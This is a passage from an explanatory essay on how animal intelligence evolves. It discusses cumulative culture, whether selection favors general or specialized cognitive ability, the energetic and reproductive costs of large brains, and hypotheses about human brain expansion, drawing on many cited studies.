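The clustering may also be partly an illusion, because only living animals can take tests and most living groups are fairly young. A reptile that solved puzzles 200 million years ago would have left no record of it. Mussini replies that virtually no extinct lineage shows the right combination of features, apart from the fossil relatives of today's clever animals. This reply is reasonable, but it relies mostly on brain size, and a soft-bodied animal like an octopus might leave no trace. *Kawingasaurus*, which had an enlarged forebrain, lived more than 250 million years ago, so brain enlargement, at least, is not confined to recent times.

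### One origin of cumulative technology

Other animals lack technology that accumulates. Many learn from one another, but in humans each generation keeps earlier improvements and adds to them, so people use things no individual could have invented alone. Mussini considers this accumulation the minimum requirement for a technological civilization and finds only one case of it.

Some animals show partial forms of cumulative culture. New Caledonian crows cut probes from the leaves of *Pandanus* trees. The designs vary from place to place, and differences in habitat don't fully explain the variation. The designs may be stepwise modifications of an older one, though the crows have not kept improving them as people do. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn from trained bees how to open a two-step puzzle box that no untrained bee had managed to open. Learning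 from others what one could not work out alone is part of cumulative culture, but the researchers had to train the first bees.

Neanderthals come much closer. They made composite tools in several steps, used fire and produced ornaments, and there is some evidence that their culture was cumulative. But they split from our line only about half a million years ago, long after our shared ancestors had begun making stone tools, so they don't count as a second origin.

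Even on a fairly strict count, then, ape-like problem solving has evolved several times, but cumulative technology has evolved only once. Mussini does not think the final step was especially hard, because the human line took less than 10 million years to get from an ape-like starting point to the present. However, the speed of the one lineage that succeeded is poor evidence about the chances of the rest. Parrots may have had most of the relevant abilities for 30 million years, and neither they nor dolphins have developed cumulative technology.

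## Whether selection acts on general ability or on separate skills

A cockatoo that opens locks and also makes tools might use one broad ability for both, or two narrow ones that evolved separately. Larger brains could evolve in either case, since the extra neurons could hold more special-purpose skills without making the animal any better at learning something new.

### Selecting for problems that have not come up yet

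Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, raised the best-known objection to the idea that selection builds broad abilities. If a problem comes up generation after generation, animals that solve it slightly better leave more offspring, and their descendants inherit a dedicated solution. But a problem that has never come up has never affected who left offspring, so it is hard to see how selection could build an ability to solve it.

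Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) add in *The evolution of general intelligence* that a broad ability seems to have more drawbacks than benefits. It seems to need more brain tissue than a dedicated skill, and it helps only if the animal manages to learn something useful with it. A mind with no built-in guidance would also have too much to attend to and too many possible actions to consider in the time available. An animal that considered every possible explanation for a shadow passing overhead would eventually react too late to escape a hawk.

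One answer is that selection can favor animals that cope with the unexpected as long as unexpected things keep happening, even if no particular drought or strange food ever comes back. Burkart and colleagues cite evidence that bird species that invent more new behaviors have larger brains, and that larger-brained birds and mammals have been better at colonizing new places.

The psychologist X. T. Wang suggests another answer in a commentary published with the article. Counting helps an animal compare patches of food, size up rivals and keep track of favors. One counting ability that serves all three tasks takes fewer resources than three separate ones. Each task is an ordinary recurring problem, so selection could favor the shared ability even if the animals never met a new problem. This is the simplest solution to the puzzle, though it guarantees only as much breadth as the old tasks required.

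Burkart and colleagues favor social learning as the explanation. A young animal that watches its mother doesn't have to work out what deserves attention, so it more reliably develops useful skills from a flexible brain. But Andrew Whiten, who helped develop this idea, notes in another commentary that copying can also replace thinking. Chimpanzees crack nuts only in far West Africa, although chimpanzees from elsewhere can learn to do it by watching. Most chimpanzees that crack nuts evidently don't need to be clever enough to invent the technique. Social learning also has trouble explaining octopuses, which solve problems but live mostly alone.

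### Specialists

Selection can build narrow skills. Birds that store food, like the scrub jays that kept track of their worms, have an unusually good memory for where and when they hid it. According to Burkart and colleagues, such adaptations typically don't help with problems they did not evolve to solve. Hyenas match the larger monkeys in social skills, but nobody has shown that hyenas are especially clever at anything else.

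Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social tasks but worse on physical ones. If a single ability determined performance on both kinds of task, the same group should do better on both.

However, a skill that looks narrow may come from broad learning. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. Practice has made the skill fast and effortless, as it does with solving equations. Researchers therefore need to know how a skill develops before they can call it an inherited specialization.

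### Differences among individuals

Much of the case for generality comes from test batteries, in which researchers give each animal several different tasks and check whether the same individuals do well on all of them. If they do, g explains much of the variation in scores, as it does in humans (about 40 percent). Burkart and colleagues collected the animal studies, including these:

| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | Variation explained by the first factor |
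|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% |
| Bowerbirds (2011) | 21 | 6 | 27.5% |
| Bowerbirds (2013) | 11 | 6 | 44% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% |

Much of each percentage would appear even if the tasks were unrelated. With five tasks, the first factor always explains at least 20 percent, and chance correlations push the figure higher. By a rough calculation, if 16 birds were tested on six unrelated tasks, the first factor would explain about a third, much like the robins'. Stronger evidence would be every task loading on the factor in the same direction, which six unrelated tasks would do only about once in 32 tries. For 241 mice and five tasks, chance would give about 24 percent. The mouse result of 38 percent is well above that, but it corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.22.

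The mouse studies are the most convincing because researchers extracted a general factor, g, and also tested what might explain it. In one experiment with 43 mice, differences in fear, general activity and physical ability did not explain g. In others, mice with high g paid attention more selectively and were better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out familiar ones. Training working memory also raised g.

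The primate results are mixed. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins and found a general factor. A study of 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks also found one, and genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it, though some tasks hardly loaded on it. An earlier study of 106 chimpanzees, using much the same tasks, found two factors instead of one. But it found no single factor in 105 young children either, and since humans do have g, the method may have missed it in both species. Some of the macaques' 48 percent may simply reflect old monkeys doing worse at everything, since their ages ranged from under 15 to over 29 and scores on the factor declined with age.

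Research on other animals has not settled the matter. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report a general cognitive structure in pigeons, while Aellen and colleagues (2021) found no evidence of general intelligence in a fish species. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* identifies a common factor in dogs but treats it as a statistical construct until other evidence ties it to general intelligence.

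Results from pheasants show why that caution is necessary. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* tested the birds only on learning which of two colors led to a reward, and one factor explained 36 percent of the variation. That is about as much as in the mice, even though the pheasants' tasks were all of one kind. A factor of this size could therefore reflect only how fast an animal learns associations.

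### Correlation without a general faculty

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can all correlate positively without any general ability behind them. Imagine a species of bird with four skills, each of which uses three resources:

| Skill | Resources |
|---|---|
| Finding stored food | Long-term memory, beak control, sense of direction |
| Dealing with rivals | Long-term memory, self-control, eyesight |
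| Opening nuts | Beak control, self-control, hearing |
| Avoiding predators | Sense of direction, eyesight, hearing |

For each bird, toss a coin for each of the six resources and award 1 point for heads and 0 for tails. A bird's score on a skill is the sum of its three resources. No resource helps with more than two skills, but any two skills have one resource in common. Each score has a variance of 3/4 and each pair of scores has a covariance of 1/4, so every pair correlates at 1/3. With four skills, the first factor explains

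(1 + 3 × 1/3) / 4 = 50 percent

of the variation, more than g typically explains in humans. Call these the patchwork birds.

A hypothetical species of all-rounders does have a general ability. It adds 0 or 1 point to all four skills, and each skill also uses two resources of its own. Any two skills again share one of their three resources, so every pair correlates at 1/3 and the first factor explains 50 percent of the variance. Someone who saw only the correlations could not tell the two species apart.

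Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) conclude in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that g is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, and that it reveals little or nothing about how a mind works. The cognitive scientist Franck Ramus extends Thomson's argument in his commentary. He argues that most genes active in the brain affect several of its properties, and each property affects several abilities, so positive correlations between abilities should appear even in a mind made entirely of specialized parts.

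Harmful mutations could have the same effect. In their commentary, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out that random changes to a complicated system usually make it worse, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to lower all of them. They therefore expect to find g in most animal species, whether or not those species have general intelligence. Correlated benchmark scores in AI models don't prove generality either.

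Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed animal data in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* and argued that reducing many scores to a few components can mislead if done incorrectly. They recommended mixed models, which can estimate the relationships among abilities without first merging them into one factor. In a case study of animals whose relatedness was known, these models revealed genetic associations that would otherwise have been missed. The pheasant study gives another reason to examine the correlations separately, citing three earlier studies with 15 pairs of tasks each, in which 26 of the 45 correlations were below 0.25.

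Experiments can distinguish a patchwork bird from an all-rounder, which correlations cannot do. Improving a patchwork bird's eyesight would help it only with rivals and predators, while improving an all-rounder's general ability would help it with everything. The training experiments in mice are the nearest real equivalent, and their results support some broadly useful process, probably selective attention. But attention might be one of several widely shared resources, so these results don't show that there is a single general faculty.

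### Differences among species

Correlations between test scores can have different causes among individuals than among species, and one can exist without the other. Suppose one animal scores 8 on a first test and 9 on a second, while another of the same species scores 9 and 8. In a second species, one animal scores 2 and 3, and another scores 3 and 2. Within each species, the animal that does better on one test does worse on the other, but the first species outscores the second on both. Researchers write G for a general factor in differences among species, to distinguish it from g, the general factor in differences among individuals.

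Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for reports of primates inventing new behavior, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food. They added published records of tactical deception and corrected for how much researchers had studied each species. Across 62 species, one component explained 65 percent of the variation in these five measures. All ten correlations between the measures were positive, from 0.51 to 0.74, far higher than in the mice. High scores had evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

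Laboratory results also suggest that primates differ in general ability. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others* (Deaner and colleagues, 2006) combined nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates. A general factor correctly predicted 85 percent of the rankings, and great apes ranked highest. Reader and colleagues' scores correlate with this factor, so biased field reports are unlikely to fully explain those scores.

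Shuker and colleagues offer several other explanations. Primates with good depth perception and skillful hands may do better at many tasks for that reason alone. Leaf-eating primates tend to live in smaller groups and use fewer tools, so separate adaptations to each part of that way of life would still correlate. Observers of a large group also watch more animals at once, so they will record more of every behavior.

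Reader and colleagues' data count against the group-size explanation. Of their five measures, only deception correlated significantly with group size, at 0.30, and the other four correlations were between −0.05 and 0.12. Diet is a better explanation, because species with broader diets also extracted more hidden food and learned more from others. But controlling for diet breadth reduces the correlation between those two behaviors only from 0.68 to about 0.61. The explanation based on eyesight and hands is harder to dismiss, because eyesight and hands would also affect performance on laboratory tests.

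Some direct comparisons found no general factor, including *A Modular Mind?* (Amici and colleagues, 2012), which analyzed 17 tasks given to 99 individuals of seven primate species and found neither g nor G. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that species of similar general ability would differ mainly in their specialties. The second point is plausible because four of the seven species were great apes, but it also means G may be useful only for broad comparisons, such as between apes and lemurs.

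### What selection could be favoring

Selection acts on what animals do, regardless of which abilities produce the behavior. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports one link between performance and survival in the wild. There is less evidence about general cognitive ability (g) itself, which correlated with mating success in one of the two bowerbird studies but not in the other.

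Fernandes and colleagues found that the abilities most closely tied to G differ most among primate species. Burkart and colleagues infer from this that selection acted mainly on G. Arden and Zietsch object that G is a statistical variable, so selection cannot act on it directly, though it might act on some real trait that G reflects. Burkart and colleagues answer that even if general ability emerges from many processes, selection can favor animals in which those processes work well together.

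The example of the imaginary birds suggests that this dispute matters less than it seems, at least in the short run. If selection favors only finding stored food, and raises each of the three resources behind that skill by 0.2 points, the patchwork birds' score for finding food rises by 0.6. Each of their other skills rises by 0.2 because it shares one of those resources. The all-rounders improve by the same amounts. In both species, selection for one narrow skill improves every skill the animals already have. Correlated gains across primate species are therefore good evidence that abilities often rise together, but not that selection favored generality.

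When a new problem came up, the all-rounders' general ability would help by definition, while the patchwork birds would benefit only if the problem needed something they already had. But a lineage with many widely useful resources might still handle most new problems, so a patchwork could gradually approach general intelligence.

The most informative test is therefore whether an animal can use in one domain what it learned in another. Burkart and colleagues note that few researchers have looked for such transfer. In her commentary, the psychologist Irene Pepperberg describes a grey parrot that learned to say "none" when two objects had no feature in common or no difference between them. Without further training, it used the word when two objects did not differ in size, and later for a quantity that was missing from a collection. The parrot transferred the word to new questions, but within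 a system of labels that people had spent years teaching it.

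## When a larger brain pays and when it is lost

Extra neurons use energy and take time to grow, whether they give an animal one broad ability or several narrow ones. Large-brained species also tend to have fewer offspring. Selection favors a larger brain only if its benefits to survival and reproduction outweigh these drawbacks.

### The same brain in a long life and a short one

The number of daughters a female can expect to leave is roughly

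chance of surviving to breed × daughters per year × years of breeding

Suppose the same increase in brain size appears in two species. In both, it prevents a fifth of deaths but cuts yearly births by 10 percent and delays maturity by half a year. Adults breed for 20 years on average in one species and for one year in the other. For simplicity, the risk of death is the same at every age, and the better survival of the young counts only during the extra half-year before maturity.

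| | Long-lived species | Short-lived species |
|---|---|---|
| Average breeding life | rises from 20 to 25 years | rises from 1 to 1.25 years |
| Births per year, compared with before | 90% | 90% |
| Young that survive the extra half-year | 98% | 67% |
| Lifetime daughters, compared with before | 110% | 75% |

The larger brain raises lifetime reproduction in the long-lived species but lowers it in the short-lived one, entirely because it delays maturity. A third of the short-lived animals die during the extra half-year they need to mature. With these numbers, the larger brain leaves lifetime reproduction unchanged in a species that breeds for about 3.4 years. Even in the short-lived species, it would raise lifetime reproduction by 5 percent if it delayed maturity by only one month.

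Simulations of learning give similar results. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated animals could spend part of their lives learning which foods were best, but they could not forage while they learned. Twenty steps of learning take up 4 percent of a 500-step life but 40 percent of a 50-step life. Learning evolved less often in the short-lived animals, and when it did evolve, they chose food less well than the long-lived ones.

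Liedtke and Fromhage (2019), in *Need for speed*, found that a short life can instead favor fast learning. Their simulated foragers had to practice before they could use the richest foods. Investment in fast learning was highest when life was just long enough to master one of these foods, and it fell as lives grew longer because slow learners then had time to catch up. A long life therefore gives the benefits of learning more time to outweigh the resources spent on it, but reduces the need to learn quickly. Liedtke and Fromhage suggest that this may help explain the learning ability of octopuses, most of which live no more than about two years.

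Larger brains seem to slow primate reproduction considerably. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) cites comparisons in which species with relative brain size one standard deviation larger first gave birth 0.6 standard deviations later and had a yearly birth rate 0.5 standard deviations lower. Their maximum lifespan was only 0.2 standard deviations longer, which is probably too little to make up for the slower reproduction. Song and van Schaik looked for an offsetting benefit in field records of 18 wild primate species, and found that the young of larger-brained species were more likely to survive to breeding age. The difference was already visible at age one, when infants can do little for themselves, so the researchers credit the parents' protection and feeding. But mothers in slow-breeding species may simply take fewer risks, which would keep more of their young alive regardless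 of brain size. A sample of 18 species is too small to separate these explanations with much confidence.

### Finding the energy

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 to 25 percent of the energy an adult spends at rest, according to Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*. Growing animals spend an even larger share on their brains, sometimes more than half of the energy they take in. The brain's energy supply has to be constant, because an interruption can damage it permanently. The substances the body makes from stored fat can meet only 60 to 70 percent of the brain's needs.

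In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that our ancestors freed this energy by shrinking the gut, another organ that uses a lot of energy. Richer food needs less digestion, so a better diet would have allowed a smaller gut and left more energy for the brain. Later tests support the hypothesis mainly in cold-blooded animals. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that among the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika, species with larger brains have smaller guts, and Heldstab and colleagues cite similar results for frogs and toads. But they report little or no sign of the trade-off in birds, bats, mammals as a whole, or primates, the group the hypothesis was meant to explain.

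Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik broadened the idea into the expensive brain hypothesis, which says that an animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less for anything else, including growth and reproduction. The hypothesis is hard to refute because a reduction in almost any other use of energy would fit it. It also makes a prediction that is easier to test, that brains should be smaller where food regularly runs out, and the evidence for this is good. In a comparison of 1,104 mammal species, hibernators had smaller brains for their body size than their non-hibernating relatives. Among birds, migrants have smaller brains than species that stay put, and the farther a species migrates, the smaller its brain. Mammals with more body fat also tend to have smaller brains, perhaps because fat and cleverness are alternative ways to survive a lean season. Humans are an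 exception, with large brains and a lot of body fat.

Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, tested the hypothesis on fish, amphibians and reptiles as well as birds and mammals. They compared newborn size with brain size in 2,580 species and body temperature with brain size in 1,059. Across vertebrates, species with larger newborns and warmer bodies had larger brains for their size, and each factor strengthened the effect of the other. Brains take a lot of energy to grow, and parents that produce large young supply more of that energy early on. This helps explain why sharks and rays, many of which nourish their embryos and bear large young, have relative brain sizes close to those of some birds even though most are cold-blooded.

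Van Schaik co-wrote all three papers, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Still, the 2025 results fit a pattern in which lineages acquire, for unrelated reasons, the means to support a large brain. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* (2025) suggests that a constantly warm body first evolved because it let mammals stay active at night and birds fly farther. If so, many lineages never evolved larger brains because they lacked a precondition that selection for intelligence would not have produced.

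The amount of energy a brain needs can also evolve. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (2026) describes ants whose brains have evolved to use less energy.

### Breeding animals for brains and for learning

To test whether a larger brain causes these disadvantages, which comparisons among species can't show, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for brain size and published the first results in 2013. They set up three separate stocks of 75 breeding pairs each, and from each stock they bred one line for large brains and one for small. Because they couldn't weigh a live guppy's brain, they let each pair breed, then dissected the parents and kept the offspring of those with the largest or smallest brains for their body length.

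After only two generations, brain size differed by about 9 percent. Large-brained females were better at learning whether two symbols or four marked where food was. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20 percent in males and 8 percent in females, and produced about 19 percent fewer young in their first brood. A follow-up, *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, found that the large-brained fish did not make up for the smaller gut by eating more readily or digesting food more efficiently. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

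The benefits are less certain than the costs. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the number test showed that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons. Yet *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size did not predict how 96 females from the seventh generation learned a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. The clearest benefit was survival. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived about 13.5 percent better than small-brained ones in artificial streams with a predatory fish. It found no such benefit for males, which are brightly colored and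 easier to spot.

Aiello said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted similar work on mammals such as mice. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* later described mice bred for high or low resting metabolism. The high-metabolism mice learned better than the others, although their brains were no larger and their guts were larger.

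Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability. They let flies lay eggs on two fruit jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Hours later they offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter therefore left more descendants. After about 15 generations, the populations had become markedly better at avoiding that jelly. They also learned better about jellies not used in the selection, so selection on one task had improved learning somewhat more broadly.

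In 2003 Mery and Kawecki made fly larvae compete with a standard strain for scarce food. Larvae from populations bred for learning competed less well than larvae from unselected ones. The larvae had nothing to learn in this contest, so merely having the ability seems to have put them at a disadvantage. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found a trade-off between learning and lifespan. Flies bred for learning had lives about 15 percent shorter, and flies bred for long life learned almost 40 percent less well when young. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies adapted to poor food evolved to be worse learners.

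Guppies and flies had enough genetic variation to evolve larger brains or better learning within a few generations. If these changes had no drawbacks, wild populations would presumably have evolved them already.

### What the brain might be for

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains are advantageous because they help animals change their behavior when conditions change. Daniel Sol and colleagues tested this in 2005 with records of more than 600 times people released birds outside their native range. Species with larger brains relative to their body size were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they invented new ways to feed. In 2007 Sol and colleagues compared 236 bird species and found lower adult mortality in the larger-brained ones.

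Islands provide another test, since food there can vary unpredictably from year to year. *How to behave when marooned* lists a comparison of more than 1,900 bird species in which island species had larger brains than mainland ones. It also lists a comparison of 40 crow and raven species in which brain size did not predict which ones colonized islands. Both results would make sense if the birds evolved larger brains after they reached the islands.

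The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued more generally, in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), that the function of cognition is to help organisms deal with complex environments. But a complex environment is not enough to favor flexible behavior. Suppose wet and dry years call for different ways of foraging, mistakes are equally bad in both, and 80 percent of years are wet. An animal that always forages as if the year were wet is right 80 percent of the time. One that judges by the weather and is right 75 percent of the time does worse, even if its brain uses no extra energy. If wet and dry years are equally common, however, the inflexible animal is right only half the time, so being right 75 percent of the time is a large improvement. Selection favors flexibility when conditions vary a lot and the animal can tell them apart.

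In the neural-network model, learning disappeared even from the long-lived population when the best food changed only slightly, and only once every 100 generations. Natural selection adjusted the animals' inborn preferences quickly enough to keep up with the changes, so time spent learning was wasted. A stable environment can therefore favor a less intelligent animal.

According to the social brain hypothesis, the complexity that favors a larger brain comes from other members of the species. An animal in a stable group has to keep track of its rivals, its allies and the relationships between other members. Species that live in larger groups do tend to have larger brains, both among primates and among whales and dolphins. However, in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species, a much larger sample than earlier studies had used, and found that diet predicted brain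 size better than group size or mating system did. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25 percent larger than those of leaf-eaters of the same body weight.

Defenders of the social hypothesis reply that group size is a poor measure of social demands, since maintaining close bonds takes more thought than living among many strangers. Pair-bonded species have larger brains in several groups of birds and mammals. But the hypothesis doesn't hold within the great apes, and lemurs that live in groups have much smaller brains than monkeys facing similar social problems. *Why big brains?* describes much remaining uncertainty about which pressures enlarged primate brains.

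The link between diet and brain size has two possible explanations. Fruit ripens at different times in different places, so finding it takes memory. It is also richer in energy than leaves, so fruit-eaters can support a larger brain whatever they use it for. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether foraging was the reason larger brains evolved or merely supplied the energy for them.

Carnivores fit the social hypothesis poorly. Swanson, Holekamp and colleagues scanned the skulls of 36 species and found no effect of social complexity on overall brain size, though more social species had a relatively larger cerebrum (*Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans*, 2012). Species that ate mostly vertebrates had the largest brains. Michaud and colleagues tested 13 possible influences on brain size in 124 species, and the best model for the whole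 order included none of the social measures. That model explained only 12 percent of the variation in relative brain size. Larger-brained carnivores had larger home ranges, but their species occupied smaller parts of the world, which doesn't fit well with the idea that big brains help animals settle new places.

Cephalopod brains evolved separately from those of vertebrates, so they provide an independent test of the hypothesis. Kiran Basava and colleagues compared 79 species and found that those living on the seafloor in shallow water had larger brains, but they found no link between brain size and social life. Most octopuses live alone, die young and never feed their offspring, so their brains can't depend on the long lives and prolonged parental care that seem to matter in primates.

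Heldstab and colleagues think social skills enlarge brains less often than foraging skills do because social skills seldom bring in food. They also warn that a large brain may improve many abilities at once, in which case researchers can easily mistake a by-product for the original advantage.

### How brains shrink

Selection favors a smaller brain when the benefits of a large one fall or the food supply fails. The extinct cave goat *Myotragus*, which lived on the Balearic Islands with no large predators, had a brain about half the size expected for a similar mainland animal. The dwarf hippos of Madagascar also had unusually small brains. Heldstab and colleagues attribute such losses to occasional famines on islands that the animals could not leave. Island birds evolved larger brains, perhaps because they can fly elsewhere for food.

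Animals that stop moving can lose far more. A sea squirt starts life as a swimming larva with a small brain, then attaches itself to a rock and breaks most of that brain down. Clams and mussels belong to the same phylum as octopuses, but they have no head and only a few simple clusters of nerve cells. Some parasites have lost even more. The myxozoans, microscopic parasites of fish and worms, descend from relatives of jellyfish and have lost their nervous system entirely. A host provides food and shelter, so a parasite has little need for a nervous system.

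Learning ability can also decline while an animal's surroundings stay much the same. The New York Times (2014) reported on an experiment by Brian Hollis and Kawecki in which each male fruit fly got a single mate without competing for one. After a few dozen generations, the males were worse at learning.

Domestication has shrunk the brains of many mammals. Domestic cattle have brains about a quarter smaller than those of aurochs, their wild ancestors, after allowing for body size. Fighting bulls have lost less than dairy cattle, which people have bred for docility. Farmers feed and protect their animals, but they also choose calm ones, so a smaller brain may be a side effect of selection for tameness. But farmed American mink that escaped in Europe regained nearly all of their lost relative brain size within about 50 generations.

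Such losses help explain how brains could grow in many lineages without an overall trend, since each increase lasts only while conditions favor it.

### Brain size and extinction

A larger brain that helps individuals may still endanger their species. In 2016 Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared brain size with conservation status in 474 living mammals. Larger-brained species were more vulnerable, but across the whole sample the effect was indirect. It came from longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, which slow a population's recovery from losses. Among primates, larger brains were associated with greater vulnerability even after the researchers accounted for slow reproduction.

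A study of recent extinctions by Dembitzer and colleagues seemed to contradict this. They compared 50 extinct species with 291 living ones and found that the survivors' brains were on average 83 percent larger for their body size, or 53 percent larger after allowing for differences between orders. Part of the gap therefore reflects which kinds of mammal died out. Ground sloths, for instance, had small brains and all died out. But much of the gap remains within orders.

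The two studies reached different results partly because they measured different outcomes. Dembitzer and colleagues recorded which species went extinct, while Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues used extinction-risk ratings for living species. The earlier extinctions had also already removed many large species with small brains, so brain size could have mattered then but make little difference among the survivors.

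The threats have also changed. Flexible behavior may have helped mammals avoid human hunters or find new food as the climate shifted, but it helps less when people clear a forest. Manuela Gonzalez Suarez, a co-author of the 2016 study, told Inside Science that "no amount of clever thinking" can save animals in small, exploited and fragmented populations. Large-brained mammals may be especially exposed to this danger. The University of Reading's *Survival of the thickest* describes a study of 656 land mammals in which species with bigger brains lived at lower densities, apparently because each animal needs more food.

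Earlier work found no such extra risk for large-brained birds. The 2016 study suggested that large brains don't reduce reproduction in birds as they do in mammals, but Heldstab and colleagues cite evidence that they reduce it in birds too. Gonzalez Suarez called humans the best example of a mammal that benefits from a large brain, because people live long, keep their children alive and so increase quickly in number.

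## What selection acted on in the human lineage

The benefits of large brains today don't show why they evolved. Selection may have favored the ability to solve problems of every kind, or it may have favored something narrower, such as finding food or attracting mates, and produced general intelligence as a side effect. Humans are the only undisputed case of human-level general intelligence. If that intelligence was a side effect of pressures peculiar to the human lineage, the human case is poor evidence that selection tends to produce it.

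### How hominin brains grew

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. The earliest had brains of around 350 ml, and the average for *Homo sapiens* peaked at about 1,500 ml late in the Old Stone Age, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023). Dunbar finds that the australopithecines, the hominins that came before our genus, *Homo*, had brains typical of primates their size. Brain size began to rise steeply when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago.

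*Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) uses skulls from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago to compare six models of how average brain size changed. A gradual increase fitted by far the best. The average could have risen because brains grew within lineages, because larger-brained lineages appeared, or because smaller-brained ones died out. Growth within lineages accounted for 88 percent of the increase when the fossils were sorted into few lineages, and 64 percent when they were sorted into many.

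Brain size grew more slowly than one might expect from the typical strength of selection in living populations. Du and colleagues combined that strength with an estimate of how readily brain size responds to selection, and got an increase of about 0.0017 percent per generation, or about 20 percent over 300,000 years. Growth within lineages was slower than this in every period but one. The researchers infer that bouts of selection for larger brains alternated with periods of stability or random drift. Fossil assemblages typically mix remains from about 100,000 years, so they can't show the separate bouts.

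In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied 285 skulls and found that brain size relative to body mass increased within species, and faster in later species than in early ones. They conclude that no single, constant pressure drove the whole expansion. But 184 of the skulls had no individual body mass estimate, so the researchers drew values at random from the range for the species and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. If body mass also increased within a species over time, random draws could hide some of that growth and make the increase in relative brain size look larger than it was.

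Other researchers see a less steady rise. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds that brain size grew from 2 million to 1.5 million years ago and again from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change before and between those periods. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that such pauses count against explanations based on social pressures within species, which should have produced smoother growth. That doesn't follow if the pressures came and went, as Du and colleagues suggest.

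Not every branch of *Homo* ended up with a large brain. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, stood about a meter tall and had a brain of around 430 ml, roughly the size of an ape's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that it still made sophisticated tools. Either its ancestors' brains had shrunk or they had never grown much.

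Our own brains may have shrunk too, though researchers dispute this. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated a decrease to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that people had come to rely more on knowledge held by the group. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalyzed the data the following year and found no such decrease. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) that brains shrank within the last 10,000 years.

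### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What the larger brain was for | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding and processing food | Brains grow where food is hard to get but skill makes it easier |
| Social competition | Outwitting rivals | Brains grow in an arms race, because rivals' brains grow too |
| Sexual selection | Impressing mates | An exaggerated trait that uses a lot of energy and does little for survival |
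| Cultural | Learning useful skills from others | Brains and shared knowledge grow together, each speeding up the other |

Comparisons between species have given conflicting results on diet and the social brain hypothesis, so they have not settled which explanation is right. If large-brained primates live in large groups, living in large groups may have selected for larger brains, or larger brains may have made large groups possible.

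In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus favors sexual selection as the explanation for human intelligence, following the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. A trait that animals use to choose mates can become extreme even if it hinders survival, as the peacock's tail did. Dornhaus argues that other explanations can't account for human uniqueness, because many large mammals lived on the African savanna and many primates live in groups, but only one lineage evolved human-like intelligence. Early human populations also didn't grow as brains got larger, which Dornhaus takes as a sign that larger brains brought little ecological success. Sexual selection would explain why the trait is rare, why it evolved fast, and why its survival benefits are hard to find.

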